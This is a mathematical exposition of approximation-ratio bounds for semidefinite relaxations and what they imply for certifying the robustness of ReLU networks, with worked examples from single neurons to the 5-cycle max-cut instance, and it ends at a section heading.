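# Approximation-Ratio Bounds for Semidefinite Relaxations and What They Say About Neural-Network Certificates

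## How a network certificate becomes a semidefinite program

A semidefinite relaxation is a method of bounding the answer to a quadratic optimisation problem that is too hard to solve exactly. It replaces the problem with a convex one that standard software can solve. For a maximisation, the optimal value of the convex problem is never below the true optimum, though it may be well above it. For certain families of problems, theorems bound the ratio of the relaxed value to the true one, by a constant or by the logarithm of the number of constraints. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the best known of these theorems in 1995, and Yurii Nesterov and the team of Arkadi Nemirovski, Cornelis Roos and Tamás Terlaky proved others.

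Since 2018, researchers have used semidefinite relaxations to prove that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its output in an unwanted way. Such a proof is called a certificate. A network of ordinary size has thousands of quadratic constraints, so it matters whether the approximation-ratio theorems apply and, where they do not, how loose the bound can become. Both depend on the exact form of the constraints.

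### The certification question

The usual test case is a classifier. The network takes an input, for example the pixel values of an image, and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Between the input x₀ and the scores lie hidden layers. Each one multiplies the values of the previous layer by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies the ReLU function max(0, y) to every entry:

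xₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Wₖxₖ + bₖ)

Small, deliberate changes to an input can alter a network's prediction even when a person would not notice them. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, define the certification question as whether the predicted class of an input x̄ stays the same for every input whose entries each lie within a given radius ρ of the corresponding entries of x̄. These inputs form a box. The common alternative is a ball, which contains the inputs within Euclidean distance ρ of x̄.

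The margin against a rival class, which is the correct class's score minus the rival's, is a linear function of the last hidden layer. If the smallest margin over the box is positive, the rival can never win. Each rival needs its own minimisation, so a problem with ten classes needs nine. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) instead maximises the rival's score minus the correct class's and checks whether the maximum is negative.

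Finding the smallest margin exactly is often NP-hard. An attack, or search for a bad input, gives only an upper bound on the smallest margin, and a failed attack does not prove that the input is safe. A certificate needs a lower bound. If that bound is positive, the input is safe. Otherwise, the input may still be safe, but the bound does not prove it.

### One neuron as three constraints

The ReLU function has a kink and is not itself quadratic, but its graph has an exact quadratic description. Let y be the value that enters a neuron and z the value that leaves it. Then z = max(0, y) holds exactly when

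z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = y, and the inequalities rule out the smaller one. Since y is a linear function of the previous layer, it needs no variable of its own. Raghunathan and colleagues built their relaxation on this encoding.

Quadratic constraints can also describe the input set. An entry x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which gives one constraint per input entry. A ball needs only one constraint in total, ‖x − x̄‖² ≤ ρ². For a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 784 inputs (one per pixel of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits), the count is as follows.

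| Constraint | Form | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Activation not negative | z ≥ 0 | 1,000 |
| Activation not below its input | z ≥ y | 1,000 |
| ReLU equation | z(z − y) = 0 | 1,000 |
| Box on the inputs | (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0 | 784 |
| Optional: known range of each activation | (z − l)(z − u) ≤ 0 | 1,000 |
| Optional: one constraint per pair of neurons | see below | 499,500 |

The optional rows are redundant in the original problem because every true run of the network satisfies them, but they can still make a difference in the relaxation. Without the activation ranges, Raghunathan and colleagues could not certify more than 90% of their test points. Ueda and colleagues, however, call these ranges unhelpful and say they worsen the problem's numerical conditioning in deep networks.

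The pairwise constraints come from Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. ReLU has slope between 0 and 1, so for any two neurons i and j

(zⱼ − zᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ − (yⱼ − yᵢ)) ≤ 0.

In their experiments pairs within one layer did not tighten the bound, while pairs across layers did.

### Dropping the rank condition

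A quadratic function of a vector x has the form q(x) = xᵀAx + 2bᵀx + c, where A is a symmetric matrix. The general quadratically constrained problem is

maximise q₀(x) subject to qᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

An equality counts as two opposite inequalities, and a linear constraint has A = 0. For a network, x contains the input and all activations, and q₀ is the negative of the margin. OPT is the true optimum of this problem.

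A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite, written A ⪰ 0, if xᵀAx is never negative, and indefinite if xᵀAx takes both signs. A constraint qᵢ(x) ≤ 0 with a positive semidefinite matrix describes a convex set, such as a ball. The matrix of the ReLU equation, however, is indefinite, because the form z² − zy equals 1 at y = 0, z = 1 and −1 at y = 2, z = 1.

To derive the relaxation, let v = (1, x) be the vector x with a 1 in front. Let M be the symmetric matrix with c in the top-left corner, b along the rest of the first row and column, and A in the remaining block. Then q(x) = vᵀMv. This is a weighted sum of products of entries of v, which are the entries of the matrix Y = vvᵀ. Hence q(x) = ⟨M, Y⟩, where the brackets denote the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices. Any quadratic function of x can be written this way as a linear function of Y.

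The matrices Y that arise in this way are exactly those with 1 in the top-left corner, Y ⪰ 0 and rank one. The condition on the corner and the condition Y ⪰ 0 together define a convex set, so all the difficulty sits in the rank. The semidefinite relaxation simply drops it:

maximise ⟨M₀, Y⟩ subject to ⟨Mᵢ, Y⟩ ≤ 0 for all i, Y₁₁ = 1, Y ⪰ 0.

The optimal value of the relaxed problem is called SDP. Each feasible x of the original problem gives a feasible Y with the same objective value, so SDP ≥ OPT. However loose this bound is, if SDP is negative, then OPT is also negative and the margin is positive on the whole box. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, recall that SDP equals OPT exactly when the relaxation has an optimal solution of rank one.

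A single neuron is enough to produce a gap. Let x range over [−4, 1], let z = max(0, x), and maximise z. The true optimum is 1. In the relaxation the unknowns are the entries of Y, here Y[x], Y[z], Y[xx], Y[xz] and Y[zz], and the constraints read

Y[z] ≥ 0, Y[z] ≥ Y[x], Y[zz] = Y[xz], Y[xx] ≤ 4 − 3Y[x].

Setting Y[x] = 7/12, Y[xx] = 9/4, Y[xz] = Y[zz] = 25/16 and Y[z] = 25/24 satisfies all of them and gives a positive semidefinite matrix, so the relaxed value is at least 25/24, which is about 4% too high.

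### The dual: adding up constraints

There is a different route to the same kind of bound, and it yields a proof that a reader can check by hand. Look for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and a number ζ such that

ζ − q₀(x) + Σ λᵢqᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every x, feasible or not.

At a feasible point, each λᵢqᵢ(x) is zero or negative, so q₀(x) ≤ ζ. The multiplier of an equation may have either sign because its term is zero. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix M is positive semidefinite, so the condition on ζ and the multipliers is a linear matrix inequality. Minimising ζ under this condition is also a semidefinite program, the dual of the relaxation.

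Control engineers know this method as the S-procedure. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, trace its practical use back to work on the stability of nonlinear systems in the 1940s. For the single neuron above, the multipliers 1/6 for the box and 2/3 for the ReLU equation give the identity

25/24 − z = (1/6)(x − 2z + 3/2)² − (1/6)(x + 4)(x − 1) − (2/3)z(z − x).

On the right-hand side, the square is never negative, the middle term is nonnegative for x in [−4, 1], and the last term is zero for a ReLU neuron. So z ≤ 25/24. The same argument holds in the relaxation, so the relaxation's value is exactly 25/24.

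DeepSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, is the S-procedure for a whole network. The claim to prove is cᵀf(x) ≤ d for all x in the input set, where f(x) is the vector of outputs. One matrix, P, gathers the multipliers of the input constraints; another, Q, gathers those of the activation functions; a third, S, encodes the claim. If

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

has a solution (the sum is the negative of a positive semidefinite matrix), the claim is true. The functions M_in, M_mid and M_out only place the blocks in the right rows and columns, with the weights and biases as coefficients. Minimising d then gives the best upper bound that the method can prove. Azuma and colleagues point out that DeepSDP is the dual of the semidefinite relaxation of the ReLU problem. It therefore stands on the opposite side of the same construction from the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues,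 apart from the choice of optional constraints.

The dual value is never below the relaxed value, which is never below OPT, so both are valid upper bounds on OPT. If a dual solver stops early, its multipliers still prove a valid bound as long as they satisfy the matrix inequality. But a feasible, suboptimal Y does not prove a bound, because its objective value is below SDP and may be below OPT.

The two optimal values agree if both programs are strictly feasible, meaning that each has a feasible point at which its matrix is positive definite (its quadratic form is positive except at zero). Strict feasibility tends to fail in deep networks. Ueda and colleagues tested it on small ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, for MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, in 512-bit arithmetic. The solver finished its strict-feasibility test on 98% of instances at each depth tried from two to eight layers,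 on 18% at ten layers and on none at sixteen. From ten layers on, the test value in the solved cases was zero up to numerical error, so no strictly feasible point existed. The inequality between the bounds still holds, since it doesn't require strict feasibility, but the value a solver prints may be wrong, so a careful user would check the multipliers separately. Ueda and colleagues suggest that the loss of strict feasibility, more than the usual explanation of running time, may be why leading verifiers seldom use semidefinite methods. Running time matters too, since Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor.

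### A random vector that obeys the constraints on average

The proofs of the approximation theorems all treat the matrix Y as a table of average products, Y = E[vvᵀ], where v = (1, x) as before and x is now a random vector. The first row of Y holds the means of the entries of x, and the rest holds their second moments, the averages of xᵢxⱼ. Such a table is always positive semidefinite, because uᵀYu is the average of (uᵀv)² for any vector u. Conversely, every positive semidefinite Y with 1 in the corner is the table of some random vector, such as a Gaussian with the right means and covariances. The inner product ⟨M, Y⟩ is the average of q(x).

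Solving the relaxation therefore means choosing a random vector that maximizes the average of q₀ while keeping the average of each qᵢ at most zero. An ordinary feasible point is a constant random vector. If the chosen random vector satisfied every constraint in every draw, some draw would have a q₀ at least as large as the average, and SDP would equal OPT. Any gap therefore comes from draws that violate a constraint while other draws offset the violation in the average.

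The optimal table for the single neuron comes from a random pair (x, z) that equals (3/2, 3/2) with probability 25/36 and (−3/2, 0) with probability 11/36. Both outcomes obey the ReLU equation, but the first lies outside the box, since (x + 4)(x − 1) is 2.75 there instead of at most zero. At the second outcome the same expression is −6.25. The weighted average of the two values is zero, so the box constraint holds on average.

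With two neurons, the relaxation can allow violations of the ReLU equation itself. Raghunathan and colleagues use inputs x₁ and x₂ between −ε and ε, neurons z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the objective z₁ + z₂. The true maximum is 2ε, but the relaxed value is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. One random vector that attains it fixes x₁ at ε and sets x₂ to ε or −ε with equal probability. When x₂ = ε, z₁ should be 2ε but is 1.71ε, and when x₂ = −ε, it should be zero but is 0.71ε. These two violations of z₁(z₁ − y₁) = 0, where y₁ = x₁ + x₂, have opposite signs and cancel on average.

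The older linear relaxation, which replaces the graph of each ReLU with the smallest triangle around it, gives 3ε for this problem. It treats the neurons one at a time, whereas the condition Y ⪰ 0 constrains all the variables jointly. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) says this coupling gives the SDP an advantage over linear relaxations that increases with network depth, but still describes the remaining gap as significant in most settings. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives a relaxation for ball inputs that is exact when a single ReLU layer acts directly on a ball centred at zero.

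### Rounding

Rounding turns the random vector back into a feasible point. One solves the relaxation, picks a distribution with the optimal table of second moments, draws a vector from it, and repairs any constraints the vector violates. The table fixes only the averages of products, so many distributions match it, and a good choice keeps the loss from repair small.

The repair can also give a bound on how far the relaxed value exceeds the true one. Suppose OPT is positive and, for every problem in some family, the repaired vector provably keeps on average at least a fraction 1/α of the relaxed value. No feasible point has a value above OPT, so OPT ≥ SDP/α, and the relaxed value is at most α times the true one. The proof doesn't require knowing OPT, so it can cover a whole family of hard problems at once.

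For the single neuron, a natural repair moves x to the nearest point of [−4, 1] and recomputes z. The outcome 3/2 becomes x = 1, z = 1, which is the true optimum, and the other outcome keeps z = 0. The average of z after the repair is 25/36, so this argument gives only the bound SDP ≤ 1.5 OPT, while the actual ratio is 1.04. Guarantees of this kind are upper bounds on the looseness, and the relaxation may be much tighter on a particular problem.

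In a larger network, the repair is just as easy, since we can move the input into the box and run the network forward, but it is hard to bound how much this changes the objective. The classical proofs do so for homogeneous problems, which have squares and products of variables but no linear terms. In these problems, replacing x with −x changes neither the objective nor the constraints, so the random vector can have mean zero. ReLU constraints such as z ≥ 0 do not have this symmetry.

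### One constraint and several

With a single quadratic constraint, convex or not, the relaxation is exact as long as some point satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. Vladimir Yakubovich established this result in 1971, and Pólik and Terlaky give three proofs of it. The rest of this report covers how far the relaxation can be from exact when there are several constraints.

In general, the gap between the relaxed minimum and the true minimum can be arbitrarily large. Pólik and Terlaky open with the constraints u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, which imply uv ≥ 1, although no combination of them with nonnegative multipliers proves it. The relaxation only requires the constraints to hold on average over a random vector (u, v). Suppose this vector is (t, −t) or (−t, t) with equal probability, where t ≥ 1. Both means are zero and both squares equal t², so every constraint holds on average,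 but uv is always −t². Since t can be arbitrarily large, uv has no lower bound in the relaxation, while its true minimum is 1. Adding the redundant constraint uv ≥ 0 raises the relaxed minimum only to 0.

The relaxation can be unbounded even without linear constraints. Pólik and Terlaky also give an example with three homogeneous constraints in three variables, all strictly satisfied at (1, 1, 1). The objective is a quadratic form that is nonnegative wherever the constraints hold, so its true minimum is zero. But for a random vector with mean zero, variances 2 and covariances −1, each constraint function averages −0.2, which satisfies the relaxed constraint, and the objective averages −0.6. Scaling this vector up makes the average objective arbitrarily negative, so the relaxed minimum is minus infinity.

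## What a ratio measures and what a yes-or-no certificate needs

The relaxation in the last example is useless by any measure because its minimum is minus infinity. When the minimum is finite, how loose the relaxation looks depends on the measure. Most approximation theorems bound a ratio, but a certificate depends on whether the relaxed minimum falls below a fixed threshold.

### Three measures of looseness

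For a maximisation with a positive optimum, the ratio is SDP/OPT. The additive gap is SDP − OPT, in the units of the objective. The range-relative gap divides the additive gap by the distance between OPT and MIN, the smallest value that the objective takes on the feasible set:

(SDP − OPT) / (OPT − MIN).

If an objective ranges from −4 to 8 and the relaxed maximum is 10, the ratio is 1.25, the additive gap is 2, and the range-relative gap is 1/6.

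Authors state the same result in different ways. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) lists three numbers that readers confuse in a theorem of Nesterov about the maximum of xᵀAx over vectors x with entries ±1, where A is positive semidefinite. Rounding keeps on average at least 0.637 of the relaxed value, the ratio of the relaxed value to the true maximum is at most π/2 ≈ 1.57, and the relaxed value exceeds the true maximum by at most 57%. All three follow from the inequality (2/π)·SDP ≤ OPT, where SDP is the relaxed value and OPT is the true maximum. Terminology also varies. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) uses "absolute approximation ratio" for an error relative to the maximum and "relative approximation ratio" for an error relative to the range.

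*Global Quadratic Optimization via Conic Relaxation* (Nesterov, 1998) uses the range to state its bounds for indefinite forms. It defines an estimate ψ of the maximum as having relative accuracy μ if |ψ − OPT| ≤ μ(OPT − MIN). Because of the absolute value, an estimate below OPT can count as accurate even though it cannot certify anything, so it matters whether the estimate is an upper bound.

The measures can disagree completely. *Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds for Indefinite Homogeneous Quadratic Optimization* gives the problem of minimising x₄² subject to

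x₁x₂ + x₃² + x₄² ≥ 1, −x₁x₂ + x₃² + x₄² ≥ 1, x₁²/2 − x₃² ≥ 1, x₂²/2 − x₃² ≥ 1.

The first two constraints imply |x₁x₂| ≤ x₃² + x₄² − 1, and the last two imply |x₁x₂| ≥ 2x₃² + 2, so x₄² ≥ 3. But a random vector with x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0, and x₁ and x₂ independently equal to 2 or −2 satisfies all four constraints on average, so the relaxed minimum is 0. The ratio for a minimisation is OPT/SDP, which is infinite here, although the additive gap is only 3.

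The range-relative gap can also be infinite. In an example of Nesterov's, a linear equation leaves only one feasible vector of signs, so the maximum and minimum are equal, but the relaxed maximum is strictly larger.

### Adding a constant to the objective

Adding a constant c to the objective q₀(x) raises OPT and MIN by c. It also raises SDP by c, because the constant multiplies Y₁₁ in the relaxation, and Y₁₁ equals 1. The additive gap and the range-relative gap therefore stay the same, but the ratio becomes (SDP + c)/(OPT + c), which is closer to 1 if c is positive and further from 1 if c is negative.

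The maximum-cut problem, for example, asks for a split of a graph's vertices into two groups such that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If xᵢ = ±1 marks the group of vertex i, the edge between i and j contributes (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2. In a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three edges. The relaxation replaces the signs with random numbers of mean square 1, and each product with its average. The mean square of the sum of the three numbers cannot be negative, so the three average products add up to at least −3/2, and the relaxed value is (3 + 3/2)/2 = 2.25. Subtracting half the number of edges from the objective changes the true and relaxed values to 0.5 and 0.75, which lowers their ratio from 8/9 to 2/3 but leaves their difference at 0.25.

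| Objective on the triangle | MIN | OPT | SDP | Ratio | Additive gap | Range-relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges cut | 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Edges cut minus 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Half the edges is a natural amount to subtract because every graph has a cut with at least that many, a result that *Maximum Cuts and Fractional Cut Covers* (2026) credits to Paul Erdős in 1965. *Max Cut and the Smallest Eigenvalue* (2008) also treats the problem without this constant, under the name Max Cut Gain. Its objective is the fraction of edges cut minus the fraction not cut, so the optimum is ε exactly when the best cut contains a fraction 1/2 + ε/2 of the edges. Goemans and Williamson's bound of 1.138 for the usual objective then gives only SDP ≤ 0.138 + 1.138ε for the gain. This bounds the ratio by 1.138 + 0.138/ε, which is about 15 at ε = 0.01.

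A constant can also bring a problem within reach of a theorem. Over vectors of signs, adding λ to every diagonal entry of an n × n matrix A adds nλ to xᵀAx, and a large enough λ makes the matrix positive semidefinite. As Gasnikov and colleagues note, this does not change the original problem except by a constant. Nesterov's bound applies to the shifted objective, and removing the constant again gives

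SDP − OPT ≤ 0.571(OPT + nλ).

The result is a bound on the additive gap, and a weak one if nλ is much larger than OPT.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a classifier's margin is 10 − q(x), where q is a homogeneous quadratic whose maximum over the input set is 8. The true minimum margin is 2, so the input is safe. If the ratio is π/2, or about 1.57, the relaxed maximum of q is 12.57 and the certified margin is −2.57. The relaxation satisfies the bound in Nesterov's theorem but fails to certify the input.

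Applying the ratio to the margin does not help. The relaxation of a certification problem maximises the negative of the margin, here q(x) − 10, and the optimum is negative when the input is safe. The ratio requires a positive optimum, so it has no meaning for safe inputs, which are the only ones that can be certified. One has to bound the ratio for q first and then subtract the 10.

Let the claim be that q(x) ≤ τ for every allowed input, and let ρ now stand for a worst-case ratio, so that SDP ≤ ρ·OPT. The method proves the claim when SDP ≤ τ. The ratio bound guarantees this only if

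OPT ≤ τ/ρ.

With τ = 10 and ρ = 1.57, OPT must be at most 6.37, so the true margin must be at least 3.63. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2020), in *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization*, prove a bound of 3 ln(√3·K) for K constraints describing ellipsoids with a common centre. For K = 1,000 this ratio is 22.4 and OPT must be at most 0.45, so the guarantee covers only inputs whose true margin is more than 95% of the threshold.

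When OPT is between τ/ρ and τ, the claim is true, but the ratio bound doesn't settle whether the method can prove it. The method can prove it exactly when the additive gap is no larger than the true margin, τ − OPT. A range-relative gap of at most μ therefore guarantees a certificate if μ(OPT − MIN) ≤ τ − OPT. Adding the same constant to q and τ doesn't change this condition, but the condition depends on MIN, and so on inputs that pose no danger. If q ranges from −40 to 8 and τ = 10, even μ = 0.1 allows an additive gap of 4.8, which is more than the true margin of 2.

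A poor ratio never makes a certificate unsound, because SDP is never below OPT. *Coupling policy iteration with semi-definite relaxation to compute accurate numerical invariants* (2011) relies on the same fact in program analysis. It uses the relaxation to bound the values that a program's variables can take, and these bounds are over-approximations however loose they are. With a large ρ, or without any theorem, the method has no guarantee of certifying every safe input, though it may still do so. For the single ReLU neuron, the ratio bound of 1.5 guarantees a proof of z ≤ τ only for τ ≥ 1.5, but the relaxation proves it for every τ ≥ 25/24.

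A ratio bound can also help interpret a failure. Since OPT ≥ SDP/ρ, a relaxed value above ρτ proves the claim is false. With τ = 10 and ρ = 1.57, a relaxed value above 15.7 means some allowed input violates the claim, while a value between 10 and 15.7 leaves the claim undecided. With ρ = 22.4, the undecided interval extends to 224.

Rounding can then search for the violating input. The guarantee for rounding holds on average over random draws, so a single draw may fall short. Gasnikov and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that one draw comes within a given distance of the guaranteed average. Their bound implies that, in Nesterov's problem, 170 independent draws are enough to find a vector that attains at least 0.626 of the relaxed value with 99% probability.

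### From ratios to certified radii

Researchers often report a certified radius, the largest radius of the input set at which the method still proves the claim. How an approximation ratio affects the certified radius depends on how fast the objective grows as the radius increases.

Suppose first that q and the constraints are homogeneous, with an input set of radius r around zero. Scaling every vector by r multiplies q by r², so OPT = ar² and SDP = br² for some constants a and b with b ≤ ρa. The claim q(x) ≤ τ is true up to radius √(τ/a), and the method proves it up to radius √(τ/b). The certified radius is therefore at least the true radius divided by √ρ.

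The loss is greater for a Lipschitz constant. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most Lr, so an input with margin m is safe within radius m/L. If the relaxation overestimates L by a factor of up to ρ, the certified radius may shrink by the full factor ρ, to m/(ρL). If the relaxation instead bounds L² to within a factor of ρ, the radius shrinks by at most √ρ again.

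| Worst-case ratio ρ | Objective grows with r²: guaranteed share of the true radius | Bound on L: guaranteed share of m/L |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 79.8% | 63.7% |
| 22.4 | 21.1% | 4.5% |

For an exact radius of 0.1, a ratio of 22.4 guarantees a radius of 0.021 in the first case and 0.0045 in the second. The last column uses the radius that the exact Lipschitz constant would certify as the comparison. The nearest input that changes the prediction may be farther away, since the margin need not fall at its maximum rate all the way to that input.

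Some theorems bound a radius directly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider a linear dynamical system in which each entry of the matrix can vary by up to a common multiple of its given tolerance. They seek the largest multiple at which a single quadratic function proves that all these systems are stable. A semidefinite program gives a lower bound on this multiple, and the true value is at most π/2 times the lower bound. This factor applies to the radius without a square root, because the theorem already compares levels of perturbation.

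The same looseness can look small or enormous depending on how it is measured. In another of their results, a semidefinite program finds an ellipsoid that encloses a sum of given ellipsoids. In n dimensions, its volume is at most (π/2)^(n/2) times the smallest possible, which is a factor of about 6 billion for n = 100. Measured by average length, the excess is at most about 25%.

### All instances, one instance and an average

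A ratio theorem describes the worst instance in a family. De Oliveira Filho (2018), in *On the Integrality Gap of the Maximum-Cut Semidefinite Programming Relaxation*, studies the integrality gap, the largest possible ratio between the relaxed value and the value of an optimal cut. *Automating the Search for Small Hard Examples to Approximation Algorithms* (2025) likewise defines an algorithm's ratio as a supremum over all inputs, and calls the inputs that attain it the hard example set. An instance outside that set can have a much better ratio.

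Gasnikov and colleagues give such a case. Take n unit vectors, evenly spaced over a half circle, and choose a sign for each so that their sum is as long as possible. The squared length is a quadratic form with a positive semidefinite matrix, so Nesterov's bound of 1.57 applies. For large n the true maximum is about 4n²/π², or 0.405n². The relaxed value is n²/2. It can't be larger because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is n/2 and the diagonal entries of the relaxed solution add up to n. The ratio therefore approaches π²/8, or about 1.23. If we rescale the problem so that OPT is 8, the relaxed value is about 9.87, which is just low enough to certify a threshold of 10.

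Some guarantees cover only instances whose data meet a condition. *On the Quality of a Semidefinite Programming Bound* deals with sparse principal component analysis, the search for a combination of a few variables that accounts for much of the variance in a data set. It derives conditions on the covariance matrix under which OPT is at least a given fraction θ of SDP. The ratio is then at most 1/θ for data that meet these conditions, though it may be larger for other data sets.

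Finding the exact ratio for a single instance requires OPT, which is hard to compute. But any feasible point has a value v ≤ OPT, so if v is positive, SDP/v is an upper bound on the ratio. *A Slightly Lifted Convex Relaxation for Nonconvex Quadratic Programming with Ball Constraints* (2023) also compares the relaxed value with a feasible one. It counts an instance as solved if their relative gap is below 10⁻⁴ and the relaxed matrix is numerically close to rank one. For a network, an attack can supply v, so a large SDP/v may come from a loose relaxation or a weak attack.

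*Semidefinite approximation for mixed binary quadratically constrained quadratic programs* (2013) computes a bound of this kind, adapted to minimisation, for 300 random instances and reports its mean, maximum and standard deviation. Even the maximum applies only to those instances. An average also does not determine how many inputs a method can certify. Suppose that two inputs both have OPT = 8 and τ = 10. If their ratios are 1 and 1.4, their relaxed values are 8 and 11.2, so only the first is below the threshold and the method certifies only that input. If both ratios are 1.2, the average is the same, but both relaxed values are 9.6 and the method certifies both inputs.

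## Sign constraints: bounds that do not grow with their number

The approximation theorems with the smallest constants cover problems in which every variable must be 1 or −1. Written as a quadratic constraint, this condition is xᵢ² = 1, so a problem with n variables has n constraints:

maximise xᵀAx subject to xᵢ² = 1 for i = 1, …, n.

Since the problem is homogeneous, the relaxation needs only the matrix X of average products, without the row and column for the means:

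maximise ⟨A, X⟩ subject to Xᵢᵢ = 1 for all i, X ⪰ 0.

For a given n the constraints are always the same, so the ratio depends only on the objective matrix A.

| Objective over sign vectors | Largest possible ratio SDP/OPT |
|---|---|
| All off-diagonal entries of A nonnegative | 1 |
| Weight of a cut, with nonnegative edge weights | 1.138 |
| A positive semidefinite | π/2 ≈ 1.571 |
| Bilinear: every term multiplies a variable of one group by a variable of another | between 1.713 and 1.782 |
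| Zeros on the diagonal of A, other entries arbitrary | of order ln n |

If no off-diagonal entry is negative, setting every variable to 1 maximises all terms at once. The relaxation cannot exceed this maximum because its entries satisfy |Xᵢⱼ| ≤ 1. The bounds in the other rows need proofs.

### Sign rounding and the arcsine formula

Let X be an optimal solution of the relaxation. Draw a Gaussian vector ξ with mean zero and E[ξᵢξⱼ] = Xᵢⱼ, and set xᵢ = 1 if ξᵢ is positive and xᵢ = −1 otherwise. The result satisfies all n constraints in every draw, so it needs no repair. Rounding can lose value only in the objective, and the following formula gives the effect on each product:

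E[xᵢxⱼ] = (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ.

To prove it, write Xᵢⱼ = uᵢ·uⱼ for unit vectors uᵢ, which is possible for any positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal. We can then generate ξ as ξᵢ = uᵢ·g, where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. Let θ be the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ, so that cos θ = Xᵢⱼ. Only the projection of g onto the plane of uᵢ and uⱼ affects the two signs, and its direction is uniformly random. The signs differ when this direction falls into one of two opposite wedges of angle θ, which happens with probability 2θ/2π = θ/π. The average product of the signs is therefore 1 − 2θ/π, which equals (2/π) arcsin(cos θ).

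Rounding moves the average products towards zero, except for 0, 1 and −1, which stay the same. For example, an average product of 1/2 becomes 1/3.

### Goemans and Williamson's theorem for maximum cut

Let every edge of a graph have a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The weight of a cut is the sum of wᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 over the edges. An edge whose vectors form the angle θ contributes wᵢⱼ(1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxed value and, on average, wᵢⱼθ/π to the rounded cut. Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, compare the two contributions edge by edge. They show that

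θ/π ≥ α(1 − cos θ)/2 for 0 ≤ θ ≤ π, with α > 0.87856.

For angles up to π/2, the function 1 − cos θ is convex and runs from 0 to 1, so it lies below the straight line 2θ/π, and the inequality holds even with 1 in place of α. For larger angles the function is concave and lies below each of its tangents. The tangent at θ₀ = 2.331122, or about 133.6°, is

θ sin θ₀ + (1 − cos θ₀ − θ₀ sin θ₀).

The bracket is slightly negative, so 1 − cos θ is less than θ sin θ₀. The inequality therefore holds with α = 2/(π sin θ₀), which is just above 0.87856.

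Multiplying by the weights and adding over the edges shows that the average rounded cut has at least α times the relaxed weight. No cut is heavier than OPT, so OPT ≥ α·SDP, or

SDP ≤ 1.138 OPT.

The multiplication requires nonnegative weights. At a small angle, θ/π is many times larger than (1 − cos θ)/2, so rounding can greatly increase the loss from an edge of negative weight. Goemans and Williamson extend the analysis to negative weights, and a constant shift makes this possible. Replacing θ by π − θ in the inequality gives 1 − θ/π ≥ α(1 + cos θ)/2, which applies to the edges of negative weight after adding |wᵢⱼ| to each of their terms. If N is the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights, then

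SDP + N ≤ 1.138(OPT + N).

The additive gap is therefore at most 0.138(OPT + N).

### The 5-cycle

A ring of five vertices with edges of weight 1 gives a ratio close to the worst case. A walk once around the ring switches sides of the cut an even number of times, so a cut contains at most four of the five edges. Four is possible, so OPT is 4.

In the relaxation, the vectors of neighbouring vertices can form an angle of 144°, because five such steps make two full turns and close the ring. Each edge then contributes (1 − cos 144°)/2 = 0.9045, for a total of 4.523. An eigenvalue argument shows that this is the maximum. The adjacency matrix of the ring, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, has smallest eigenvalue 2 cos 144° = −1.618. Since the diagonal entries of X add up to 5, the inner product of X with this matrix is at least −8.09. This inner product counts every edge twice,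 so the five edge products add up to at least −4.045, and the relaxed value is at most (5 + 4.045)/2 = 4.523. The ratio is 4.523/4 = 1.131.

Rounding cuts each edge of the 5-cycle with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the average cut contains four edges. No cut contains more, so rounding gives a maximum cut with probability 1. The gap therefore comes entirely from the relaxation. Before Goemans and Williamson's theorem, Charles Delorme and Svatopluk Poljak had studied an equivalent eigenvalue bound. The 5-cycle was the worst instance they knew, but they could not prove a ratio below 2 for all graphs.

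A solved relaxation can also supply a better bound for its own graph. Xu and Zhang (2002), in *Approximation Bounds for Quadratic Maximization with Semidefinite Programming Relaxation*, use the function

h(t) = (1 − (2/π) arcsin t)/(1 − t),

which is the share of an edge's relaxed contribution that rounding keeps when the edge's average product is t. The function is convex, with its minimum of 0.87856 at t = −0.689. Let t̄ be the mean of the edge products Xᵢⱼ, weighted by wᵢⱼ(1 − Xᵢⱼ). Convexity implies that rounding keeps at least the share h(t̄) of the whole relaxed value. All edges of the 5-cycle have t = −0.809, so the share is 0.8845 and the bound on the ratio is 1.131, which is exact. Whenever t̄ is above −0.5 or below −0.8, the share is at least 0.8835.

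### Nesterov's theorem for semidefinite objectives

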